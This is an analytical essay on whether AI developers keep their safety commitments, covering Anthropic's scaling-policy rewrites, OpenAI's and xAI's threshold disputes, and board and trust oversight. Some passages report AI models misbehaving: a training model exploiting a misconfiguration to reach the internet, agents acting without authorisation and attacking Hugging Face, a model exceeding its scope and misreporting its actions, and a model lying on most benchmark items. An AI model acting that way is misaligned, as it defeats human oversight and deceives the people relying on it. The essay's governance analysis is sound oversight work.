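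As Williams and Freund describe, Anthropic broadened the exception in the second version of its policy, in October 2024. Anthropic could now lower its own requirements if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and that developer's actions posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that Anthropic's contribution to the total risk would then be small. It is fair to call the promise conditional on competitors from late 2024, but someone who read the policy in 2023 had good reason to think it wasn't.

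Anthropic had reserved the right to revise the policy, but it had not prepared readers for a revision this large. The 2023 version required board approval for changes, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic set up. Anthropic also told readers then to expect mostly incremental updates, such as a new safety level, but its changelog describes version 3.0 as "a comprehensive rewrite". Karnofsky maintained that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments, but accepted that the company was responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

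There is no public evidence that Anthropic trained or released a model when its own policy required it to stop, so "revised away" is still the right entry. But the promise lasted 29 months, so anyone who predicted in September 2023 that it would still be in force three years later was wrong.

Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. In their view, Anthropic had three options: pause as promised, leave the promise in place and invoke the escape clause when the time came, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to maintain commitments that the company won't follow. They also value the Risk Reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. But they think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with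 unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without being as transparent about it.

Their verdict is about whether the change was good for safety. Their most relevant remark about adherence, made in passing, is that they were less worried than others partly because they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If they were right, the old text was a poor predictor of what the company would do, and a grader who gave it full credit overrated Anthropic for more than two years.

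Anthropic has since softened the wording slightly. In April 2026, version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. A later version adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases its commitments don't cover. Anthropic could decide against a pause without breaking either statement, since they say only that it may pause and would consider doing so.

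The replacement commitments are easier to keep, and the early record on them is good. Anthropic had met two of its Roadmap goals by 2 April: launching its ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. This is some evidence that Anthropic keeps promises it chose because they were achievable, but almost no evidence about whether it would keep promises that cost a large share of revenue.

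### Escape clauses in practice

Anthropic had an escape clause in version 2.2 of its policy but did not invoke it in February 2026. Invoking it would have required Anthropic to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Rewriting the policy required only the board's approval, after consultation with the Trust, and a published list of changes. An escape clause with strict conditions does little to protect a commitment if the developer can change the whole policy more easily.

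The new policy keeps some of the conditions. If Anthropic considers the industry's overall risk high and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to other developers, its Risk Report must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If this reasoning plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the industry's total. Outsiders should therefore be able to see when the company relies on its competitors' behaviour, provided it reports its reasoning accurately.

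OpenAI and Google DeepMind have kept flexibility in their commitments in different ways. OpenAI's clause about competitors, which resembles Anthropic's of 2024, lets it relax a safeguard in response to a rival's release, and an outsider can at least look for that release. Google DeepMind can add protocols instead of pausing, whatever its competitors do. It decides for itself whether the extra protocols are enough, so an outsider has no such event to look for.

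A grader can use a competitor clause to predict when a commitment will fail. The commitment is most likely to hold while the developer is clearly ahead, and least likely soon after a rival with weaker safeguards releases a model of similar ability. With wording like Google DeepMind's, a pause is unlikely from the start, even if the developer never breaks the commitment.

### The pauses of autumn 2026

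OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models in September 2026, amid intense competition, after one of its research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access during training. The company suspended reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and its internal use of frontier models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that OpenAI resumed both on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

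OpenAI used the time to cut its training environments off from the internet and to have teams of AI agents try to break out of them. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including ways to move between systems and reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed them before restarting. The company published its account on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, following a review that began after an incident in July involving the AI platform Hugging Face.

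In late September, OpenAI also announced that it would not release a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was an update to its most advanced model, but it wasn't as good as the company wanted at staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November. The launch came days before Anthropic was due to list its shares. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had postponed its own listing until the following year.

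Neither case counts as a kept pause commitment. OpenAI reportedly paused in September because of an incident, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour. It did not publicly attribute either decision to a threshold in its framework. Internal rules may have required both decisions, but a grader could not have identified beforehand which commitment was about to apply. OpenAI also decided for itself when its new defences were good enough to resume.

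The cases show that a leading developer with close rivals will accept some delay for safety reasons, which a very cynical forecaster would not have predicted. The delays were short, however. If 11 days of lost training had delayed the invented developer's new model by the same amount, the cost would have been about $220 million, or 0.6% of its run rate. A seven-week delay, roughly the time between OpenAI's announcement about GPT-6.1 Astra and the launch of its successor, would have cost about $1 billion, or 2.7%. That figure may be too high, because an update to a model already on sale would probably have brought in less than the new model in the example.

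The alternative was also expensive. A company whose models escape during training risks lawsuits and new regulation, and business customers are unlikely to want an agent that exceeds its instructions. Caution therefore largely served the company's commercial interest in this case. The two would conflict in the situation that pause commitments are meant for, when a model works well, customers want it, and the evidence of danger is a disputed test score.

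A grader should therefore keep two separate estimates. A large developer now looks fairly likely to stop for days or weeks after a visible incident. It is much less likely to stop for many months because a model has crossed a threshold, when there has been no incident and a rival is close behind. OpenAI's actions in the autumn should not raise that second estimate much.

### Revenue also pays for compliance

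A developer with high revenue has more to lose from a delay, but it can also afford more safeguards. A grader who treats revenue only as a temptation to break commitments can easily overlook the second effect. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, for example, needed filters on its models' inputs and outputs, stronger security, and people to run both. A company with little money might have meant to provide all this and failed.

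Which effect is stronger depends on what the developer has promised. Growth makes a promise to build or test something easier to afford, because the cost of developing a filter or a test doesn't rise in proportion to sales. If the developer in the example doubled its run rate to $72 billion, the $100 million for staff and computing would fall from 0.28% of revenue to 0.14%. Growth doesn't give similar help with a promise to wait, because the lost sales grow with the business. A two-month wait would still cost the developer about 3.3% of revenue.

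Money isn't always enough to keep a promise, even a promise to build something. RAND expects its highest security standard will probably require help from the national security community, which a developer can't simply buy. A rich company can also spend heavily on safeguards and still miss its own deadline. It then faces losses from waiting on top of what it has already spent.

A developer that seriously expected to pause could prepare, for example by keeping enough cash to cover lost sales and by warning investors and customers. Such preparation would be unusually good evidence of intent, because it costs money before the commitment falls due and a company that doesn't intend to pause has little reason to spend it. Anthropic made a similar promise in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, saying it would "manage our plans and finances to support a pause" while partners kept access to the models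 they already had, but version 3.0 of the policy does not contain that promise.

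## Does a precise trigger make a commitment more likely to be kept?

A developer that finds a commitment too burdensome can break it or rewrite it, and the wording affects which is easier. The main argument for precise triggers is that they make a breach hard to deny. Suppose a developer promises not to release any model that scores above 50% on a named test, and then releases one that scores 70%. Journalists, customers and its own staff can all see the breach, so it will probably damage the company's reputation. If the developer had promised only to avoid "unacceptable" models, it could nearly always claim to have kept its word. Stelling and colleagues add that an explicit limit gives outsiders a reference point for noticing when a company later loosens it.

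The argument against precise triggers is that they are brittle. A developer can break one by accident if the test measures the wrong thing. It can also adjust a model to score just under the threshold. If the threshold becomes inconvenient, the developer can delete it, perhaps with a defensible reason, since some early thresholds were probably badly chosen.

An example with invented numbers shows how these arguments interact. Suppose a breach costs a developer $500 million if outsiders recognise it, and they recognise 20% of breaches of a vague promise and 90% of breaches of a precise one. Suppose also that openly rewriting either promise costs $150 million in bad publicity. The expected cost of a breach is then $100 million for the vague promise and $450 million for the precise one.

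A purely self-interested developer would keep the vague promise if compliance cost less than $100 million, and would otherwise quietly break it. It would keep the precise promise if compliance cost less than $150 million, and would otherwise openly rewrite it. Precision therefore changes whether the developer keeps its promise only when compliance costs between $100 million and $150 million. Above $150 million, the developer would abandon either promise, but it would do so openly if the promise were precise.

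A precise trigger should help most when the developer can't easily change the text. If a revision cost $400 million, for example because it took effect only after a year's notice, the developer would pay up to $400 million to keep the precise promise but still only $100 million to keep the vague one. Precision should help very little with a promise that would cost billions to keep.

### What to check in the text

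A grader can look for five things in a commitment. The examples below are from Stelling and colleagues, except xAI's limit on lying, which Gallagher describes.

| Element | More precise | Less precise |
|---|---|---|
| Measured threshold | Google DeepMind's second framework: AI research speeding up "(e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | Its third framework: "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
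| Named test | xAI: lying on more than 50% of a benchmark called MASK | Several developers: "meaningful uplift", with no test |
| Required action | OpenAI: "halt further development" | xAI: "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" |
| Deadline | Naver: test again every three months, or when performance rises sixfold | Google DeepMind: safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
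| Decision-maker | Anthropic: the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Google DeepMind: the "appropriate governance function" |

The grader should apply the list to each commitment separately, because the same document often contains both kinds of wording. For example, xAI's full framework, published in August 2025, included the exact limit on lying but weakened the commitment to outside testing. xAI had committed in the February draft to having external teams attack its safeguards, but in August it said only that it "may" give such teams unredacted versions of its publications.

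### OpenAI: which "High" models?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A table lists each capability, the harm it could lead to, and what OpenAI must do about it. If a model is High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must, among other things, "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", meaning large-scale use inside OpenAI.

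In the column on harm, OpenAI warns that a model that could get around its monitoring might, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, compromise OpenAI's control of every other risk. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is about whether the phrase "in conjunction with" limits the requirement in the next column.

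OpenAI said in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had meant them to, and promised clearer wording in future versions. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) quoted a spokesperson who said that the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts had confirmed this. The Midas Project, which had accused OpenAI of a violation, replied that the company should have clarified an unclear rule before the release.

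OpenAI's reading has some basis, because the safeguard addresses the harm in the neighbouring column and a company could reasonably expect readers to take the two together. But the requirement itself has no such condition. Ten months earlier, when no launch depended on the answer, an outside summary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, also took the requirement to apply to any High cyber model, though it qualified this with "probably".

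A more serious problem for OpenAI is that it handled uncertainty inconsistently. It had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was High in cybersecurity, but it applied the safeguards against misuse because it couldn't rule this out. (Sam Altman, its chief executive, was less cautious and announced that the model "hits" High, according to Fortune (2026).) It also had no robust test for long-range autonomy, but there it treated the lack of evidence as a reason not to require the safeguards.

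The system card contains evidence on both sides. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in simulated network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and a US government institute saw it make new findings after tens of hours of work. But the model solved none of the challenges in an outside company's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. OpenAI monitored the model's internal use, but it reviewed the activity afterwards and acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards.

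The fairest entry is "avoided by interpretation", because the literal reading is stronger but OpenAI's is possible. One extra clause in 2025 stating which High models the rule covered would have settled the matter. That clause had nothing to do with how OpenAI measured cyber ability.

### Google: which updates?

Google has promised to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". It has given no number for "material", so nobody can prove that an increase was large enough. The Deep Think upgrade was still easy to judge, because the benchmark score had risen by more than 50 percentage points.

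Neither of Google's replies to the Midas Project addressed the size of the increase. Google eventually said it had run additional evaluations. If it did, it kept the promise, because the wording Gallagher quotes commits it to evaluating an update but not to publishing the results. The entry therefore remains "impossible to tell from outside".

A numerical threshold alone would not have helped much. If Google had promised to evaluate any update that gained ten points on a listed benchmark, outsiders would have known when an evaluation was due, but not whether Google had done it in time. For them to know that, Google would also have had to promise to publish the results by the release date. A grader who sees a precise trigger should check whether the required action will leave public evidence.

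Google DeepMind has been making its safety commitments less quantitative. It dropped the "2x" example and replaced two separate cyber thresholds, which had quantitative benchmarks, with a single shared definition. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, which leave outsiders with less to check.

### xAI: which models?

xAI's limit on lying is the most precise of the commitments in these disputes. As Gallagher describes it, xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK. This commitment has a number, a named test, a required action and an obvious deadline, and the only item missing from the list is a named decision-maker.

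A week after publishing the limit, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company replied that the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher objects that a model that carries out tasks on its own arguably poses a greater risk of loss of control than a chatbot. xAI's position has some merit, since a test of truthful answers may be a poor guide to whether a model writes sound code. But xAI could have written that exemption into the rule a week earlier. Unless the framework already exempted coding models, the entry should be "broken openly".

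The case supports the argument that precision makes problems easier to spot. Outsiders needed only two numbers, with no leak or technical knowledge. But the prospect that outsiders would notice did not stop the release, and xAI suffered no obvious penalty beyond criticism.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but it only makes sense as a rate of lying, because she puts the model just below the limit.) One explanation is that xAI worked to make the model more honest so that it would comply, which is what the rule was for. Another is that it tried different versions or settings until one passed. Chance is possible too. On a test with 1,000 questions, a model that really lied half the time would score 49% or lower about a quarter of the time. Even a precise limit can't separate safe models from dangerous ones when the scores are this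 close to it.

### Anthropic: which attackers?

Anthropic took the action its trigger required, but it narrowed the requirement first. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, for Claude Opus 4, and described this as a precaution because it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold. Days earlier, version 2.2 of its policy had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that Anthropic no longer had to protect the model's weights from sophisticated insiders (roughly, employees who have or can get access to the systems that handle the weights). Anthropic recorded the change in the policy's changelog.

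The change may have been sensible. Staff who work with the weights need access to them, and stopping a skilled employee from abusing that access is much harder than stopping an ordinary outside criminal. But Anthropic narrowed the standard just before it applied, which suggests that the company either could not meet the old wording or was not sure that it could.

The list of attackers was also one of the easier parts of the standard to check. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic described its ASL-2 security measures in detail but gave only high-level outcomes for ASL-3. A grader should mark protection against insiders as "revised away" and the rest as "kept", based on Anthropic's own account, whereas someone who had read only version 2.2 would have marked everything as "kept".

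All four disputes were about scope, meaning which models, updates or attackers a rule covers. Scope is therefore a sixth element for the list, and it may be the most important, because a company can accept the score and still argue that the rule doesn't apply. For each commitment, a grader should ask which exemption the developer would most want and check whether the wording rules it out.

### A vague trigger that OpenAI acted on

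OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity has no numerical threshold either. A model reaches it if, for example, it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal. OpenAI promised to halt further development at that point until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level.

In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face over a weekend, using several previously unknown software flaws. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought the models had reached the Critical level on a plain reading of the framework. OpenAI did not answer when Fortune (2026) asked whether they had. As with GPT-5.3-Codex, the wording was too vague for outsiders to settle the question.

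OpenAI behaved differently with its next model, Astra. On 7 August it determined that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. It then required its strictest security for work involving Astra, and monitoring whenever the model used tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold until they met the new standard. The company also estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level.

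OpenAI therefore made real sacrifices because of a trigger it had defined only in words, before it was sure the model had reached that trigger. This counts against the view that developers act only on exact thresholds. However, the Hugging Face incident had already given the company a strong reason to be careful, so the trigger may have added little.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI fully kept the promise to halt. Some Astra training already met the new requirements in August. The framework allows development to continue once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI both writes the specification and decides whether it is adequate. To judge this, outsiders would need to know when OpenAI finished the specification and what training it ran before then. A commitment to halt can look firm even when the developer alone decides when the halt ends.

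The disputed rule on misalignment safeguards in OpenAI's framework seems to have done less to strengthen the company's safeguards than an embarrassing failure in July. OpenAI admitted in August that its monitoring had not covered all training and other runs in which models used tools. By 18 November it was monitoring every internal deployment that used tools, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company attributes its stronger safeguards to the July incident.

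### Do developers with better frameworks break fewer promises?

If precision helped developers keep their commitments, those with more precise frameworks should have better records. Stelling and colleagues' scores for twelve frameworks are the best available data for a rough check. One or two researchers first scored each framework, and two others reviewed every score. The median score was 18%, and a company that adopted the best existing wording on every criterion would score only 54%.

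The frameworks were weakest on numerical thresholds and standards. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for quantitative risk thresholds, and none scored more than 10% for measurable standards that safeguards against misuse must meet, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. On policies for halting development, four companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) scored 50% and the other eight scored 25% or less. Developers are much more willing to describe who will make a decision than to say which result would force it. Ten scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model.

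The next table sets the overall scores against the four disputes.

| Developer | Framework score | Dispute | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | ASL-3 security standard | Revised away in part |
| OpenAI | 33% | GPT-5.3-Codex | Avoided by interpretation |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Deep Think | Impossible to tell from outside |
| xAI | 16% | Grok Code Fast 1 | Broken openly |

These four companies scored 26% on average, compared with 16% for the other eight. Only 16 of the 495 possible groups of four from the twelve companies (about 3%) have an average at least this high. Taken literally, this would mean that better frameworks lead to more trouble.

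The likelier explanation is that the four get more attention. They are among the leading developers, so they reach dangerous capabilities first and watchdogs follow them closely. Cohere scored 8% and has no dispute in the table, but hardly anyone is checking whether it kept its promises, and its framework contains few promises that anyone could check. Stelling and colleagues also suggest that companies further from the frontier may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

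In the table, the company with the lowest score has the clearest breach, which is consistent with the view that precision helps. But four companies can be ranked in 24 ways, so even a perfect match between scores and conduct would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Ranking the companies' conduct by seriousness also requires judgement, and a grader would be doing it after seeing the scores.

The overall score also doesn't measure precision very well, because it includes board oversight, safety culture and much else. xAI's framework scored 16%, yet it contained the most exact of the disputed promises. A better test, which nobody has run on AI developers, would score the wording of individual commitments before they came due, then compare how often a developer keeps its precise promises and its vague ones.

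So far, there is evidence that a precise trigger makes breaches easier to detect, but not that it makes them rarer. A grader should therefore raise the estimated chance of adherence only slightly for a precise trigger, and somewhat more if the developer would also find the text hard to change. The wording is more useful for predicting how a commitment will fail than whether it will. The developer will probably rewrite an exact rule that its board can amend in a week, while a rule with undefined terms or unclear scope will probably lead to a dispute over its meaning.

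The difference in detection also distorts developers' records. If two developers each broke 30% of their promises, then at the invented detection rates used earlier, outsiders would record breaches of 27% of the precise developer's promises but only 6% of the vague developer's. A grader who compared those figures directly would wrongly conclude that the precise developer broke its promises more than four times as often.

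## Do independent boards and safety committees hold a company to its word?

A precise commitment is more useful when the developer can't easily rewrite it, so a grader needs to know who else has to agree to changes. Several developers have a board, trust or committee that they describe as independent, which usually means that most of its members don't work for the company. A grader can infer little from this about what the members can do when executives want to go ahead with a risky release.

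Such a body can have four different powers:

- To be informed: executives must tell it what they have decided and why.
- To advise: executives must ask for its opinion, but may ignore it.
- To veto a release: it can stop the company from launching a model.
- To block a change to the policy: executives can't weaken the safety framework without its consent.

A committee that can veto releases for breaking the company's safety framework can enforce only what the framework currently requires, so its veto is weaker if executives can change the framework without its consent. Suppose executives want to release models that the framework forbids, and the committee would refuse 70% of such requests (the numbers are invented). If executives can rewrite the framework themselves, and do so nine times out of ten, the committee reviews only one release in ten and stops 7% of the total. If rewrites also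 need the committee's consent, and it refuses them at the same 70% rate, it stops 70%.

If a safety committee's veto doesn't depend on the framework, the committee could use it even if executives deleted every threshold. But no rule would oblige the committee to use it, so an outsider can't predict from the framework's text what the committee will do.

### Anthropic: who decides?

Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, staff experts draft each Risk Report and separate internal reviewers criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They normally tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards, but both bodies must approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on arguments about competitors.

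For most releases, the framework guarantees the board and the trust only the right to be informed. The board could still overrule the chief executive, as any company's board can, but it would have to act on its own initiative. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have required the board to approve any model above a certain capability level, which they think would have had little downside.

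Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is a member of staff who approves releases, interprets the Responsible Scaling Policy and proposes changes to it. Sam McCandlish held the job first, and Jared Kaplan took over in October 2024. Both are co-founders, so they know the company well but are not independent of it. Employees can report suspected breaches anonymously, and reports about the officer must go to at least one board member.

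The board can block a change to the framework, while the trust can only advise on it. But for the most capable models, Anthropic must commission an outside review if the trust judges that the company has cut too much from a published Risk Report.

The trust's main power is over the board. It elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), and it can also remove them. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly. It would have to persuade its directors to do so or replace them with people who would. Executives should take that threat seriously over months, but the process is a clumsy way to stop a release planned for next week.

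### Who are the trustees and directors?

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors, as the company explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, whose background is in global health, remains from that group. When the trust appointed Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, its other members besides Shah were Richard Fontaine and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. None of them owns shares in Anthropic, and the company pays them only for their time. The trustees now consult the company when they choose new members.

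When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment, it described the four trustees' experience as spanning global health, national security, law, policy and economics, but did not mention AI safety. The original five trustees included Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center. The company's share prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), still lists AI safety first among the fields in which trustees are meant to have expertise. Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the commentators on the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

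How much this matters depends on the question before the trustees. They would probably have to rely on Anthropic's staff to tell them whether a model had crossed a threshold for biological weapons, but they would need much less technical help to notice that executives wanted to delete a promise.

Anthropic's seven directors are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; Yasmin Razavi; Jay Kreps; Reed Hastings; Chris Liddell; and Vas Narasimhan. Anthropic announced that Narasimhan's appointment had given directors chosen by the trust a majority. Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell, a former White House official, make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

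### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported strong demand. New shareholders might press the company to release models sooner, but they can't outvote its founders. A company owned by seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Any four of the seven can decide how to cast those votes, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*.

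This arrangement makes it easier for Anthropic to accept an expensive delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reported that the company had warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, and that the founders had pledged 80% of their equity to charity. But the arrangement protects the founders' judgement rather than the commitments, and the founders, who run the company, may sincerely believe that it has to stay at the frontier to do any good.

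It is less clear how well the arrangement protects the trust. Anthropic originally allowed large enough majorities of stockholders to change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and planned to raise the required majorities as the trust gained more seats. The website AI Lab Watch obtained the company's charter before the listing and wrote in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that its earlier concerns about whether the trust had real power still stood in some form. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as now allowing the founders to overrule the trust if employees vote with them. He expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left.

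The trust's majority on the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it does not need a fully independent committee to nominate directors. This allows Daniela Amodei, a senior executive, to sit on the committee and help choose board candidates, even though the trust structure was meant to give outsiders control of the board.

Directors also have to consider what the company owes its suppliers. The Tech Portal reported that Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion within 12 months for purchases and leases, mostly of computing. That is just over four times its third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion. The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could afford a pause of several months. A director who proposed a much longer one would have to explain how Anthropic would pay.

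### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The staff on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group review test results and recommend safeguards. Under the company's 2025 framework, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision, and the group cannot veto it. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override the group.

The Safety and Security Committee is more powerful. OpenAI created it in May 2024 with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. Altman left the committee that September, when OpenAI made it an oversight committee of four outside directors: Zico Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman.

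The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside profit. Because its parent was a charity, OpenAI negotiated terms with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns. The committee stays with the nonprofit foundation and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own thresholds permit it.

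On paper, this is the strongest veto at any of the three companies, because executives can't disable it by rewriting the framework. They may still be able to weaken the framework, because OpenAI doesn't need the committee's consent in advance to change it. The process is much like the one for other safety decisions. The advisory group makes a recommendation, leaders decide, and the board can reverse their decision.

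The committee's independence also depends on a few people keeping two roles separate. Under the 2025 terms, Kolter, its chair, sits on the foundation's board and can observe the company's board meetings but is not a company director. Nearly all the foundation's other directors at the time also sat on the company's board. OpenAI has postponed its share listing, but directors who sit on both boards could eventually owe duties both to public shareholders and to a charity that may want to delay a product.

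The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release independently of executives. The company's February 2025 framework listed several internal councils that might approve a response to a dangerous capability, but did not specify which of them would make the final decision. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, a public company whose two founders control about half the votes, so it has no separate shareholders or trust to which a worried council could appeal.

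| Body | Informed | Advises | Can veto a release | Can block a policy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes | Yes | Yes, deciding with the chief executive | No, but helps to propose changes |
| Anthropic's board | Yes | Yes | Approval required only if the case relies on competitors | Yes |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Yes | Yes | Approval required only if the case relies on competitors | No, but can replace four directors |
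| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only indirectly, through the board |
| Google DeepMind's internal councils | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |

### Have these bodies used their powers?

The best-known attempt by an AI company's board to use its power failed. On 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors didn't need anyone's permission, but more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board resigned. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

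This was not a test of a safety commitment. OpenAI published its first framework a month later, and a law firm that reviewed the dismissal concluded that a breakdown in trust caused it, not concerns about product safety. Employees might react differently if a board stopped a release and explained the danger. Still, the episode shows that a board's legal power can have little effect if the staff side with the chief executive. At Anthropic, if Mowshowitz is right, employees and founders could overrule the trust by voting, without threatening to resign.

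Anthropic's board faced a more relevant decision in February 2026, when executives proposed dropping the promise to pause. The board could have blocked the change but didn't. Neither the directors' votes nor the trust's advice appears to be public. Semafor reported that one director defended the new policy as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he couldn't act on a temptation he knew was coming, and a pause commitment serves the same purpose.

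The directors may have approved the change because they were weak or because the argument about competitors convinced them. A grader doesn't need to know which. Directors who care about the company's mission will ask whether a change is good for the world, and they may well decide against keeping an old promise. Having no financial stake in the company gives them no particular reason to defend the commitment as written.

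Comparing companies also gives little reason to treat good governance as a sign that a company will keep its commitments. For governance and accountability, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D+. All four companies had weakened their pledges to pause. The grades are an imperfect measure of governance because they also cover whistleblowing, and with the same outcome at all four companies, the comparison can't show whether better governance delays a retreat or makes it milder. Still, someone who relied on governance to make a prediction would have wrongly expected Anthropic to keep its pledge.

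No developer seems to have publicly documented a case in which a safety body stopped a release that executives wanted. OpenAI's holds in 2026 don't clearly qualify, because no committee was reported to have overruled the company's leaders. Vetoes may have happened in private. Executives who take a committee seriously might also never propose a release it was likely to reject. The lack of recorded vetoes is therefore only weak evidence that these bodies are ineffective.

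A grader should give almost no credit for a body that executives only inform or consult. A veto deserves some credit if it doesn't depend on rules that executives can rewrite. The power to block a policy change deserves more in principle, but only if the people who hold it have some reason to defend the old promise, such as a duty to explain publicly why they allowed the change. Anthropic's board had this power, but there is no public sign that it had such a duty.

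### Do departures show whether safety staff have real influence?

The formal powers of a board or safety committee are hard to test, so some observers watch whether safety staff resign. Employees see budgets, deadlines and arguments that outsiders don't. If the people responsible for a commitment leave because nobody listens to them, oversight is probably weaker than the company's formal structure suggests.

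The strongest example is Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling AI systems smarter than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety had taken second place to products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Less than a year earlier, OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. His complaint was therefore closely connected to a commitment, and he was in a position to know whether it was true.

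Most departures are much harder to interpret. People leave because a rival pays more, they are exhausted, they disagree about research or they want to start a company. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and have since presented themselves as more careful about safety, but they also built one of OpenAI's main competitors. Large safety teams will lose more people than small ones, even if both are equally influential.

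An invented example shows how much a departing researcher's stated reason should matter. Suppose a grader thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer will keep a commitment. In a given year, a senior safety researcher leaves without explanation at 50% of the developers that keep such commitments and 60% of those that don't, so a departure like this should lower the estimate only to 45%. If the researcher instead says publicly that the company isn't funding the promised safeguard, which happens at 5% of the developers that keep such commitments and 25% of those that don't, the estimate should fall to 17%. A year without such an accusation should raise it from 50% to only about 56%.

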